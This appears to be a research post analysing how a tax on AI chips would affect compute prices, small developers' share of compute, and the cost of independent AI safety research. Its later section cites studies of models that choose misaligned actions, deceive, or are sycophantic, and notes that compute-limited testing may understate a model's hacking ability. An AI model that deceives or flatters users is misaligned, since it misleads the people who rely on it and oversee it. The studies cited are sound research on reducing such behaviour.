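Long contracts give a growing lab limited protection from the tax. If a lab triples its compute in a year and keeps all its old chips, two-thirds of its compute at the end of the year is new. It avoids the tax on that new compute only if it fixed the price before the tax was announced. The labs also have contracts that can end early. Parekh notes that either side can end SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google with 90 days' notice.

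On-demand customers would see the price change in jumps, because most providers set a fixed hourly price and change it only when too many or too few of their GPUs are in use. Amazon raised its price for eight H200s by 15 percent, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, which *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* calls the first price adjustment by a major cloud in 18 months. Between changes, a smaller supply of chips means customers more often find nothing to rent, which a price index would not measure.

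### From the hourly rate to the price of tokens

Many small users never rent a GPU and instead pay by the token to use a model that someone else runs. The tax would raise their price by an even smaller percentage, because compute is only part of what they pay for. In May, Nishball and colleagues estimated Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70 percent, which leaves less than 30 percent of the price for compute. A 7.5 percent rise in compute costs would add about 2 percent to token prices if Anthropic passed the increase on.

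The tax might not reach the price that small users pay. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Parekh reports that in the autumn, B200 rents were up 48 percent from late August, while Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49 percent. If the token price halved and costs stayed the same, compute's share of the price would double to about 60 percent, and the tax would add 4.5 percent to the price. But costs change too. In SemiAnalysis's tests, better software alone can increase the output of a single B300 fourteenfold. A tax of a few percent would be hard to notice next to changes of that size.

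Companies that host open models compete mainly on price and have thinner margins, so they would pass on more of the tax. Some have begun to buy their own chips because they can't rent enough, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, and these companies would pay the tax directly.

### The advantage of designing your own chips

The analysis so far assumes that everyone pays tax on the same kind of chip. A percentage tax at the border would favor Google over a company that buys from Nvidia, even if both responded to prices the same way, because the import value of Google's TPUs doesn't include Nvidia's profit.

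Take the $30,000 Nvidia chip that costs $7,500 to produce, and suppose that a TPU with the same performance has the same production cost. A 20 percent tax takes $6,000 from the Nvidia chip and $1,500 from the TPU. (If an outside design partner adds its own margin to the TPU, the gap is smaller. At an import value of $15,000, for example, the tax would be $3,000.)

Both taxes are 20 percent of the chip's value, but chips are a smaller part of Google's total costs. CCIA's figures imply that chips and servers make up about 62 percent of the cost of a data center, since a 25 percent tariff on them adds 15.6 percent to the total. On that basis, each $30,000 chip needs about $18,000 of buildings and other equipment. Including those costs, the tax would raise the cost of an Nvidia chip from $48,000 to $54,000, or 12.5 percent, and the cost of a TPU from $25,500 to $27,000, or 5.9 percent.

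These figures assume that buyers bear the whole tax. During a shortage Nvidia would bear most of it, and a startup that rents Nvidia chips would see no immediate change. But TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google. If the two companies could bid the same amount for production capacity before the tax, a tax that takes $4,500 more from each Nvidia chip than from each Google TPU would let Google outbid Nvidia by up to that amount. Over time TSMC would make more TPUs and fewer chips for the open market, even if its total output never changed. Small users would lose out to the extent that Google kept the extra TPUs for its own models instead of renting them out. This seems the most likely way for the tax to hurt them while chips are scarce, though the shift would be slow because chipmakers book capacity well in advance.

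A tax per unit of performance removes the advantage. Google would pay $6,000 on each TPU, the same as Nvidia's customers pay, and the cost of a working TPU would rise by 23.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the Nvidia chip. The 23.5 percent figure overstates the effect on Google's decisions, because every TPU that Google uses for its own research is one it could have rented out at the market price, and the tax is a smaller fraction of that price than of the production cost. Legislators could instead keep the percentage tax and assess in-house chips at the market price of a comparable chip, if tax officials could agree on which chips were comparable.

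### The burden of a fixed sum per chip

A flat tax per chip would raise the rent of a cheap chip by a larger percentage than that of an expensive one, just as it does the purchase price. Akash Network's median on-demand rates for August 2026 are $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300. A $6,000 tax costs the owner about 18 cents an hour over five years at 10 percent interest. If the owner passed all of this on to renters, the H100's rate would rise by 5 percent and the B300's by 2 percent. An H100 bought today is also likely to become obsolete sooner than a B300. If it earns money for only three years, the owner would need 28 cents an hour to recover the tax, which is 8 percent of the H100's rate.

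The gap is much larger per unit of work. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 system, using 8-bit arithmetic on both. A flat tax per chip would therefore be about 17 times as high per token on the H100. The tax would also give chip designers a reason to build fewer, bigger chips, which suit the labs better than they suit a university department with one server.

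The $6,000 tax would not apply to an H100 that was already installed, even if someone later rented it or bought it used. It would apply to cheap new hardware, such as low-end accelerators and older designs still in production. How many small users this affects depends mostly on how the law distinguishes AI accelerators from ordinary graphics cards.

The bigger risk to users of old chips comes from the labs' decisions about when to replace them. In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Earlier in the year, the labs had renewed their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips out of the market for shorter contracts. Any tax that makes new chips more expensive gives labs a reason to keep their old ones longer. If the tax is a fixed sum, this effect is weakest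 when the replacement is a very powerful chip, because the tax is then small relative to the price.

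## Who cuts back more when compute costs more

Small users lose share under a flat tax only if they cut back proportionally more than the frontier labs when the price rises. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that settles whether they do, and economic theory gives reasons to expect either result. If small users are much more sensitive to price than the labs, a tax that raised the price of compute by a quarter would reduce their share by about as much as the existing trend does in eighteen months.

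### The arithmetic of shares

If the price of compute rises by a fraction t, a group whose demand has a constant elasticity of ε, normally a negative number, ends up with (1 + t)^ε times as much compute as before. Dividing the result for small users by the result for the labs shows what happens to the ratio between them:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + t)^(small users' elasticity − labs' elasticity)

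When the two elasticities are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same however high the tax is.

The table shows the effect of a 25 percent price rise. Small users start with 10 percent of all compute (an invented figure) and have an elasticity of −1.

| Labs' elasticity | Small users' compute | Labs' compute | Labs' spending on compute | Small users' new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
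| −0.3 | −20% | −6% | +17% | 8.7% |
| −1 | −20% | −20% | No change | 10% |
| −1.5 | −20% | −28% | −11% | 11% |

In the first row, which is the case the objection describes, small users lose 1.3 points of share. They gain about a point if the labs are the more sensitive group. Small users lose a fifth of their compute in every row, because that loss depends only on their own elasticity.

A 25 percent rise is a severe test, because a 20 percent tax on chips would add only about 7.5 percent to the hourly rate on a long contract, even if every seller passed the tax on in full. Raising that rate by 25 percent would take a chip tax of roughly 67 percent. With a 7.5 percent rise, the small users in the first row would keep 9.6 percent of all compute.

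Small users are probably losing share already. If their 10 percent share of compute shrank at the same rate as everyone else's share in Epoch AI's illustration of the trend without a tax, it would fall to 9.2 percent after a year and 8.7 percent after eighteen months. If a tax cut small users' compute by a fifth, their compute would still grow 2.2-fold in the first year, compared with 2.75-fold without the tax.

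The formula assumes that prices rise by the same percentage for both groups, but a company that designs its own chips may face a smaller increase. In the earlier example, a tax on import values raised the cost of a working Nvidia chip by 12.5 percent and that of a Google TPU by 5.9 percent. If every lab faced the same increase as Google, small users' share would fall from 10 to 9.5 percent even if both groups were equally sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −1.

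### Grants, budgets and the race

A researcher with a fixed grant for compute has an elasticity of exactly −1. A grant of $10,000 buys 5,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour and 4,000 at $2.50, and the researcher spends the same amount either way. Cloud credits denominated in dollars work the same way. Many small users can move money between compute and other expenses. A startup can protect its training budget by delaying a hire, which brings its elasticity closer to zero. A doctoral student can drop the largest experiment and spend the money on conference travel, which makes the elasticity more negative than −1. A department that already owns its servers doesn't respond at all until it has to replace them.

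A lab that has raised a fixed sum and set aside part of it for compute also has an elasticity of −1 until it raises more. If both groups behaved this way, the tax would not change their shares of compute. The objection therefore holds only if labs spend more on compute when the price rises. At an elasticity of −0.3, they would spend 17 percent more. For Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $1.7 billion more a quarter.

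A lab might well find the money to pay the tax, because buying less compute than its rivals risks releasing a worse model and losing customers to them. The tax would apply to every lab, so in principle they could all cut back by the same proportion and keep the same ranking, but no lab could count on the others to do so. Investors also finance labs for the profits they expect years later, and a rise of a few percent in costs may not change those expectations much. Philip Luck also argues at CSIS that the largest companies can draw on cash reserves, though he limits this argument to the short term.

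During the shortage in the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis argued that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, customers will keep buying tokens at much higher prices, and the labs can keep paying more for GPUs. The firm called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". But the return on the average task is a poor guide to how buyers respond to a price change, because they cut back first on the tasks that were barely worth the money, and these may account for a large share of their tokens.

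### Why the labs might be more sensitive

Compute is the largest cost at a frontier lab, whereas a university group usually spends more on people. This difference matters because demand for an input is usually more elastic when the input makes up a larger part of total cost. If paper clips double in price, an office hardly notices, but if fuel doubles in price, an airline has to raise fares and loses passengers. The cost-share rule is one of the four Hicks-Marshall rules of derived demand, which economists use to predict how strongly a firm responds to the price of an input. Under the other three, demand is more elastic when customers are more sensitive to the price of the final product, when the firm can easily replace the input, and when the supply of other inputs is elastic.

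In the simplest version, with competitive firms and other inputs available at a constant price, the elasticity is

−[(1 − k) × σ + k × η]

Here k is the input's share of total cost, σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the firm can replace the input, and η is the absolute elasticity of demand for the final product. The formula shows that the fourth rule (a larger k makes demand for the input more elastic) holds only if η is greater than σ, that is, if customers can give up the product more easily than the firm can replace the input.

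As an invented example, suppose compute is 60 percent of a lab's costs and 20 percent of a small developer's, and σ is 0.5 for both. If η is 1.5, the lab's elasticity is −1.1 and the small developer's is −0.7, so a 25 percent price rise raises small developers' share of compute from 10 to 10.8 percent. If η is 0.2, the elasticities are −0.32 for the lab and −0.44 for the small developer, and the same price rise lowers small developers' share slightly, from 10 to 9.8 percent.

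Small developers may find compute easier to replace, though. They can fine-tune a small open model instead of a large one, or pay for tokens instead of renting a server. With η at 1.5, raising their σ from 0.5 to 1.5 changes their elasticity from −0.7 to −1.5, so they are again more sensitive to price than the labs. Labs also have substitutes, such as researchers who make training more efficient, but a lab that already employs many of them may get less from hiring another.

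The rules also fit some small users badly. A university group doesn't sell its papers, so it has no η in the ordinary sense, and its grant matters more than its cost structure. The contrast in cost shares also doesn't hold for every startup. The Information observed in April 2026 that compute costs can quickly consume the profits of startups and independent developers. A startup that trains its own models may spend as large a share of its budget on compute as OpenAI does. If so, this argument gives no reason to expect OpenAI to be more sensitive to compute prices than the startup.

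### What the measurements show

The published estimates are for ordinary cloud computing. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper about cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) found no estimate of the elasticity of demand for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training, so they collected the nearest substitutes. One study put the elasticity at −1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. A recent study found averages between −0.63 and −0.94 across groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a server), and another found about −0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed and interruptible machines.

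If the most elastic of these estimates applied to small users and the least elastic to the labs, the gap would be 0.7, as in the first row of the table, and the small users' share would again fall to 8.7 percent. Swapping the two estimates would raise their share to 11.5 percent. Only the study of groups of virtual machines hints at which users are more elastic. Its only category with an elasticity slightly beyond −1 consisted of large customers. This is weak evidence against the objection, because a large customer for virtual machines might be a bank or a retailer rather than a frontier AI developer.

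Cloud companies could produce better estimates from their own sales records, but they have commercial reasons to keep those estimates private. Wang, LaRiviere and Kannan (2019), in *Spatial Competition and Missing Data*, had data on individual customers' purchases from Microsoft's cloud, but they withheld their estimates of how one company's sales respond to another's prices to protect trade secrets. Their model would not have separated small users from large ones anyway, because they assumed that customers in the same place buying the same thing have the same tastes.

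Research on token purchases comes closer to AI but doesn't measure demand for chips. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses with important tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists were very sensitive to cost and moved to cheaper models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also ranks independent developers and small teams as the most sensitive buyers, but it doesn't estimate their sensitivity. Both papers support the second premise. However, a hobbyist who switches to a cheaper model may run just as many experiments as before, and a business that buys tokens is in a different position from a lab that buys chips to produce them.

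Spending data from the summer of 2026 suggest the opposite. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that token prices fell 40 percent between the end of June and mid-August. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49 percent among the top 1 percent of firms, 25 percent among the top 10 percent, and 9 percent at the median. The spending figures come from the payments company Ramp, which has transaction data from more than 70,000 firms. If the whole price drop had come in July and nothing else had changed, they would imply an elasticity of about −1.8 for the heaviest users and −1.2 for the median firm. On that reading, the heaviest users would also cut back most if prices rose.

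Those elasticities could be wrong in either direction. If part of the price drop came after July, buyers were responding to a smaller cut, and their true elasticities would be further from zero. But spending was already growing for other reasons, such as better models, and the calculation attributes all of that growth to lower prices. Spending at the 90th percentile had gone from 27 to 54 times the median since October 2023, so heavy users' spending was growing faster than the median long before that summer's price cuts. Ramp's data also rank firms by spending per employee, the same quantity being measured, so a firm that suddenly spends much more can enter the top 1 percent and raise its average. Flight himself says good data on prices and quantities are scarce. Still, the figures suggest total demand for tokens is fairly elastic, which in the Hicks-Marshall formula makes the labs' demand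 for compute more sensitive to its price.

No public study appears to estimate the elasticity of demand for AI compute separately for frontier labs, startups and universities. The second premise could be true, but treating it as established relies on intuition about who has more money. A rich buyer can ignore a price rise on something it buys in small amounts, but frontier labs buy enormous amounts of compute, and they buy more whenever they can afford to.

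### Who went short in 2026

GPU rents rose steeply in early 2026, but that period may not be a good trial of the tax. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, put the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 in April, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier. Longport's *算力 “阶级森严*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, describes shortages at startups backed by leading venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Hemant Taneja, who runs another such firm, General Catalyst, sent the founders it backs a survey about their access to compute. He wrote that many of them had named GPUs as one of their biggest bottlenecks.

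The large labs were also short of compute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was making "very tough trades" and leaving projects undone because of it. But the sellers' terms were harder on small customers. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, so its smallest contract cost 3.6 times as much. According to SemiAnalysis, some of the largest GPU clouds stopped renting out single eight-GPU servers.

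This is good evidence that a shortage hurts small users, but weak evidence about the effects of a tax. Rents rose because the labs and their customers wanted more compute. The labs ended up with more of it at higher prices, which happens when demand grows, however price-sensitive the buyers are. A tax would raise the price without giving the labs any new reason to buy. If it made them cut back, it would free some chips for others, and cloud companies with idle GPUs would have less reason to insist on three-year contracts.

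Some startups also responded to the shortage by buying more than they needed. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the GPU cloud Nebius, recalled at a panel held by The Information that startups in an earlier shortage had signed three- or four-year contracts without knowing whether they would survive that long. Something similar seems to have happened again. In December, brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described startups with surplus capacity. By then large buyers were having trouble, at least by Elon Musk's account in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), which reports that blocks of 1,024 or more GPUs were hard to get even at a premium.

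### The smallest useful run

An elasticity describes gradual adjustment, but some projects can't be scaled down and still produce useful results. Suppose the smallest run needed to answer a research question takes 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours. It costs about $92,000 at $2 an hour and about $115,000 at $2.50. A group with $100,000 could afford the run before this 25 percent price rise but not after it.

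The number of groups that drop out depends on how many have budgets just above the threshold. Suppose, for example, that the number of groups with at least B dollars is proportional to B^(−a), a pattern that often describes the sizes of firms and fortunes. A 25 percent increase in the cost of the run then multiplies the number of groups that can afford it by 1.25^(−a). If a is 1, a fifth of them drop out. If a is 2, which makes large budgets rarer, 36 percent do. A tax could exclude a substantial part of a field even though most of its members lost only a fifth of their compute.

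Compute shares may not reflect this at all. If the group with $100,000 spends it on smaller experiments instead, small users' elasticity stays at −1 and the table's shares don't change, but one fewer group can work at the larger scale. If the group gives up and returns the money, small users' elasticity becomes more negative than −1 and their share falls too.

A group near the threshold can get around it by pooling its budget with another group's, or by starting from a downloaded model and skipping most of the training. It can also wait, since the cost of any given run keeps falling.

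### How long a follower would wait

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) provides a way to work out how long. It defines compute efficiency as the relationship between what a developer spends on training compute and how well the resulting model performs. Efficiency improves when chips deliver more operations per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer operations. Each improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leaders.

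The model divides developers into large investors who advance the frontier, secondary companies with smaller but significant budgets, and compute-limited groups such as academics and individuals. It assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The large investors discover each new capability first. The other groups reach it later, one after another, but by then the large investors have more advanced capabilities, so access spreads without eliminating their advantage.

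A tax runs both effects in reverse. Each level of performance becomes more expensive, so fewer developers can reach it at any given time, and each budget buys a weaker model than it would have. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with a fixed budget makes up for a price rise of t in

delay = ln(1 + t) / ln(g) years

With costs falling threefold a year, a 25 percent rise delays a follower by about 2.4 months. The paper's examples suggest similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a roughly 3.8-fold fall each year, which gives a delay of two months. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. That is a 3.2-fold fall each year, which gives a delay of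 2.3 months.

The tax delays a leader with a fixed budget by the same 2.4 months. If the leader spends 100 times as much as the follower, the follower reaches each capability ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2, years later, whatever the price of compute. The gap widens only if the leader spends more in response to the tax. A leader with a price elasticity of −0.3 would be delayed by about three weeks, and the gap would grow by 1.7 months. If the leader bought as much compute as before, the gap would grow by the full 2.4 months.

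This delay doesn't grow from year to year unless the tax also slows the fall in costs. It might, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. If costs fell 2.8-fold a year instead of threefold, the distant follower would wait an extra 3.4 months, which is longer than the delay caused directly by the higher price. The leader could lose time too, since it would wait longer for the improvements it needs to go further.

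Real leaders also don't keep their spending constant. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors have increased their budgets faster than others and may keep their best techniques to themselves, so followers are probably further behind than the model implies. But when a developer releases its trained parameters, followers gain the capability without paying for the training. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a university that needs a capable model to study would usually download one long before it could afford to train it. How long the university waits then depends on when the next open model is released, and so on how the tax affects companies such as Z.ai. A tax collected only in the United States might not reach those companies at all.

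How much a delay matters also depends on the task. In tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where more compute no longer makes a model more useful, followers catch up with the leaders. A tax would barely affect the leaders there but would still delay the followers by 2.4 months. When developers compete directly, as in high-speed trading, even a slight advantage can be worth a great deal, so a leader has a strong reason to pay the tax and keep its lead.

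### Cost shocks in other industries

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a well-studied case of a rule that applied to large and small companies alike and made a market more concentrated. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of vendors for visitors from the European Union fell by 15 percent. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market, measured by the HHI, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to other vendors.

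The change happened so fast that it is hard to attribute to anything but the law. By the end of the year, vendor use and concentration were both back near their earlier levels, although the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The GDPR is only loosely comparable to a chip tax. It created legal risks that a website could reduce by dropping an obscure vendor and keeping a famous one. Complying also involves fixed costs, such as legal advice, which weigh more heavily on a small company. A chip tax is proportional to what a company buys, so it doesn't have that bias against small companies.

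*Scaling up to the cloud* (2024) compares the growth of firms that did and did not use cloud services, taking account of their size five years earlier. In one analysis, the extra growth associated with renting computing infrastructure was larger for smaller firms. If cheap rented computing helps small firms most, making it more expensive could hurt them most. But the pattern disappears when the analysis uses employment instead of sales to measure size and growth. When it separates rented computing from rented storage, the estimate for computing still favors small firms, but it is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The firms were also adopting cloud services for the first time, which removes the large initial cost of buying servers, whereas a chip tax would leave renting available but make it somewhat more expensive.

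## What independent safety research would lose

A chip tax could leave safety researchers outside the labs with less compute, even if small users kept their share of the world's total. How much research they would lose depends on what they buy. Those who study open-weight models buy or rent chips, while those who test commercial models pay for tokens. Theorists and policy researchers need little of either, so the tax would hardly affect them.

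A 25 percent chip tax would probably raise the total cost of a typical independent safety research project by only a few percent. Researchers could lose more if companies responded by releasing fewer open models, and the loss will grow as AI agents do more of the research.

### What the tax would add to a project

In the earlier example, a 20 percent tax raised hourly rents by 5 to 7.5 percent when every seller passed it on in full. A 25 percent tax would therefore raise them by roughly 6 to 9 percent. Token prices would rise by only about 3 to 5 percent if compute makes up 30 to 60 percent of the price. A university that buys its own server would face the largest increase, up to 19 percent, based on a scaled-down version of Philip Luck's estimate for a 100 percent tariff.

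Many experiments on open models are cheap. Interpretability researchers, for example, study a model's internal computations to explain its behavior. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes small add-on modules that help a model explain its own internal representations. The project took 180 to 220 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and about $300 of tokens. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to stop a model from becoming broadly harmful when someone trains it on a narrow task. Those experiments took about 1,000 GPU-hours, not counting preliminary work.

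Training models from scratch takes far more compute. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, using about 20,000 H100-hours per run. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well cut the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action from 45 to 9 percent on one set of test questions. The main comparison covered four models but took only three full runs, because the researchers built the fourth model from an existing one.

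When researchers test commercial models, their main expense is tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared nine models on tasks such as web navigation and software engineering. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the comparison cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts. These tasks measure general ability, not danger, but testing whether an agent can hack a network uses tokens in much the same way. A single attempt at each task is unreliable. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole comparison eight times would cost about $320,000.

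Every GPU-hour in the table costs $2.50, the rate Hugging Face uses for an H100. This probably overstates the bill for older chips. Rents are assumed to rise by 9 percent and token prices by 5 percent.

| Project | Compute bill without the tax | Added by the tax |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Self-Interpretation* | $800 | $60 |
| *In-Training Defenses* | $2,500 | $225 |
| Tice and colleagues, three full runs | $150,000 | $13,500 |
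| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, run once | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, run eight times | $320,000 | $16,000 |

The tax is a real problem for the large projects but only a nuisance for the small ones. A group whose $150,000 budget just covers three training runs would have to shorten them or drop one, and dropping one would make the comparison between models much less useful.

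Researchers can often save more than the tax would add. Tice and colleagues had to pay for full training runs to learn that most of the benefit came from changing only the last tenth of the training data, but a follow-up study could start from an existing model and spend roughly a tenth as much per variant. Hugging Face reports that researchers have also cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best savings are only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes another method, predicting partway through a task whether the agent will succeed.

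Testers who economize on compute, however, may report that a model is less dangerous than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that capping an agent's compute changes how capable it appears. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But the tax would shrink a 50-million-token budget only to about 48 million, which is unlikely to hide much of a model's capability.

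### How much compute academics have

Academics were short of compute long before the debate about taxing it. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that unequal access to compute threatened both academics' contribution to AI research and independent scrutiny of the industry (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). A survey of academic AI researchers that year, apparently the one by Khandelwal and colleagues, found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) adds that 85 percent of the respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

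Researchers without a cloud budget don't pay hourly rents, so the price of a new server matters more to them. If a department sets aside the same amount each year and replaces its server every five years, a 19 percent higher price means waiting almost six. During the extra year, its researchers work on aging chips and may not be able to run the newest open models.

Newer data suggest that four GPUs is still typical. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. It also surveyed 229 lead authors, partly because few papers state how many GPUs they used. The median was four GPUs and the mean was 46, so a few projects used far more than the rest. Of the types of research compared, only training models from scratch used significantly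 more GPUs.

The survey also allows a rough estimate of compute's share of a project's budget. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If four GPUs ran continuously throughout, renting them at $2.50 an hour would cost about $29,500. If each contributor cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure) and worked on nothing else, staff would cost another $81,000. A 9 percent increase in rents would then add about $2,700, or 2.4 percent of the total.

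Surveys of published papers can't show which projects researchers never tried. Someone with four GPUs will choose a question that four GPUs can answer, and the resulting paper won't show that compute was limited. Hao and colleagues found that authors with more GPUs had more papers accepted and somewhat more citations, though well-equipped universities also have other advantages. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws a more skeptical conclusion from papers on language processing. Its main analysis covers only the 5,360 of 13,921 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs.

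Most researchers also use older chips, which a tax on new accelerators would affect slowly. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often open AI papers mention each chip. It projects about 15,300 mentions of the A100 for 2026, 9,800 of the H100 and H200, and 900 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gamers, has about 6,600. Whether the tax covers gaming cards could matter more to a small university group than the rate on data-center chips.

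### Access, staff and money

Researchers can study an open model for as long as they like, but outsiders who test an unreleased commercial model need its developer's permission. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complain about the soaring cost of compute, but they also say they sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release. Many have to share one rate-limited connection to the model. Exempting these testers from the tax would not give them more time or faster access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios that expensive benchmarks, short testing windows and limited access all result from companies granting access voluntarily.

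Some tests also have large costs besides compute. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, wanted to build a harder hacking test around unpublished software flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. By comparison, the tax would add $16,000 to the cost of running the whole agent leaderboard eight times.

Nonprofits also have to compete with the labs for staff. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that fundraising limited the organization's recruiting to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, another research nonprofit, lists a $600,000 grant for compute in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support from the same funder in October. A 9 percent price rise would add $54,000 to the cost of the compute covered by the first grant, which is about 0.2 percent of the general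 support. Epoch AI may spend other money on compute, but it would have to spend far more for the tax to threaten its work.

Universities have seen larger funding shocks than this tax. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, although its total funding held steady. The success rate for applications fell from 26 to 19 percent. A researcher who loses a grant may lose the money for a student as well as for compute.

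The tax would still do some harm, because a group short of both staff and compute loses something when either becomes more expensive. But when rents rise by 9 percent, a fixed compute budget buys only about 8 percent less, and a group limited mainly by access or hiring would lose a smaller share of its research than that.

### Free tokens and free models

Some outside researchers get free tokens from AI companies, so a chip tax would not raise what they pay for them. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Cloud credits issued as a fixed sum of money give less protection, because they buy less compute if the tax raises prices.

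However, the recipients depend on the companies they study. Chan says testers have to stay on a developer's "good side", and a developer that can withdraw free tokens has another way to punish an unwelcome report. METR's founder listed free model access among the organization's conflicting incentives. Marciniak raises a similar concern about universities, where credits from a few cloud companies may steer researchers toward topics that suit those companies' platforms and make results harder to reproduce.

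A chip tax could make this dependence somewhat worse, because more groups would need donated tokens and each token would cost the donor more. A lab short of compute might also give away less. But tokens are already so expensive for a small nonprofit that an extra 3 to 5 percent would probably push few groups into relying on donations.

Companies give researchers much more through open models than through credits. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open Llama models more than any others. Even researchers with ties to a frontier lab rely on such releases. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski, who work with or for Anthropic, studied the internal workings of open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The companies that train these models would also pay the tax, unless they bought their chips where it didn't apply, and they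 might release fewer models as a result.

Losing a useful release could cost outsiders more than the tax. By reusing an existing model, Tice and colleagues avoided most of a fourth training run. At $2.50 an hour, that saved them about $45,000, more than three times what the tax would add to the other three runs. Researchers could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but they would learn less and less from them about the newest systems.

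It isn't clear that companies would release fewer models. A company that gives its model away has already decided to forgo some revenue, perhaps to win over developers or weaken a competitor, and a 9 percent rise in compute costs may not change that decision. Small models are also cheap for a large company to train. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in the example cost $50,000, a trivial amount for Google. The tax is more likely to reduce releases of the largest open models, which researchers need to study abilities that small models lack.

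### When AI agents do the research

In a typical project today, staff cost more than compute. Automated research could reverse this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200, and used the score to choose what to try next.

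Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour in tokens, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

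At those prices, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960 in tokens. If each agent also used an H200 the whole time at $5 an hour, the chips would cost another $1,200. The tax would add about $150 to the total, or 7 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the project with four human contributors. The automated project would still be far cheaper. A group that switched to agents could pay the tax and run many more experiments than before, but the number would then depend largely on compute.

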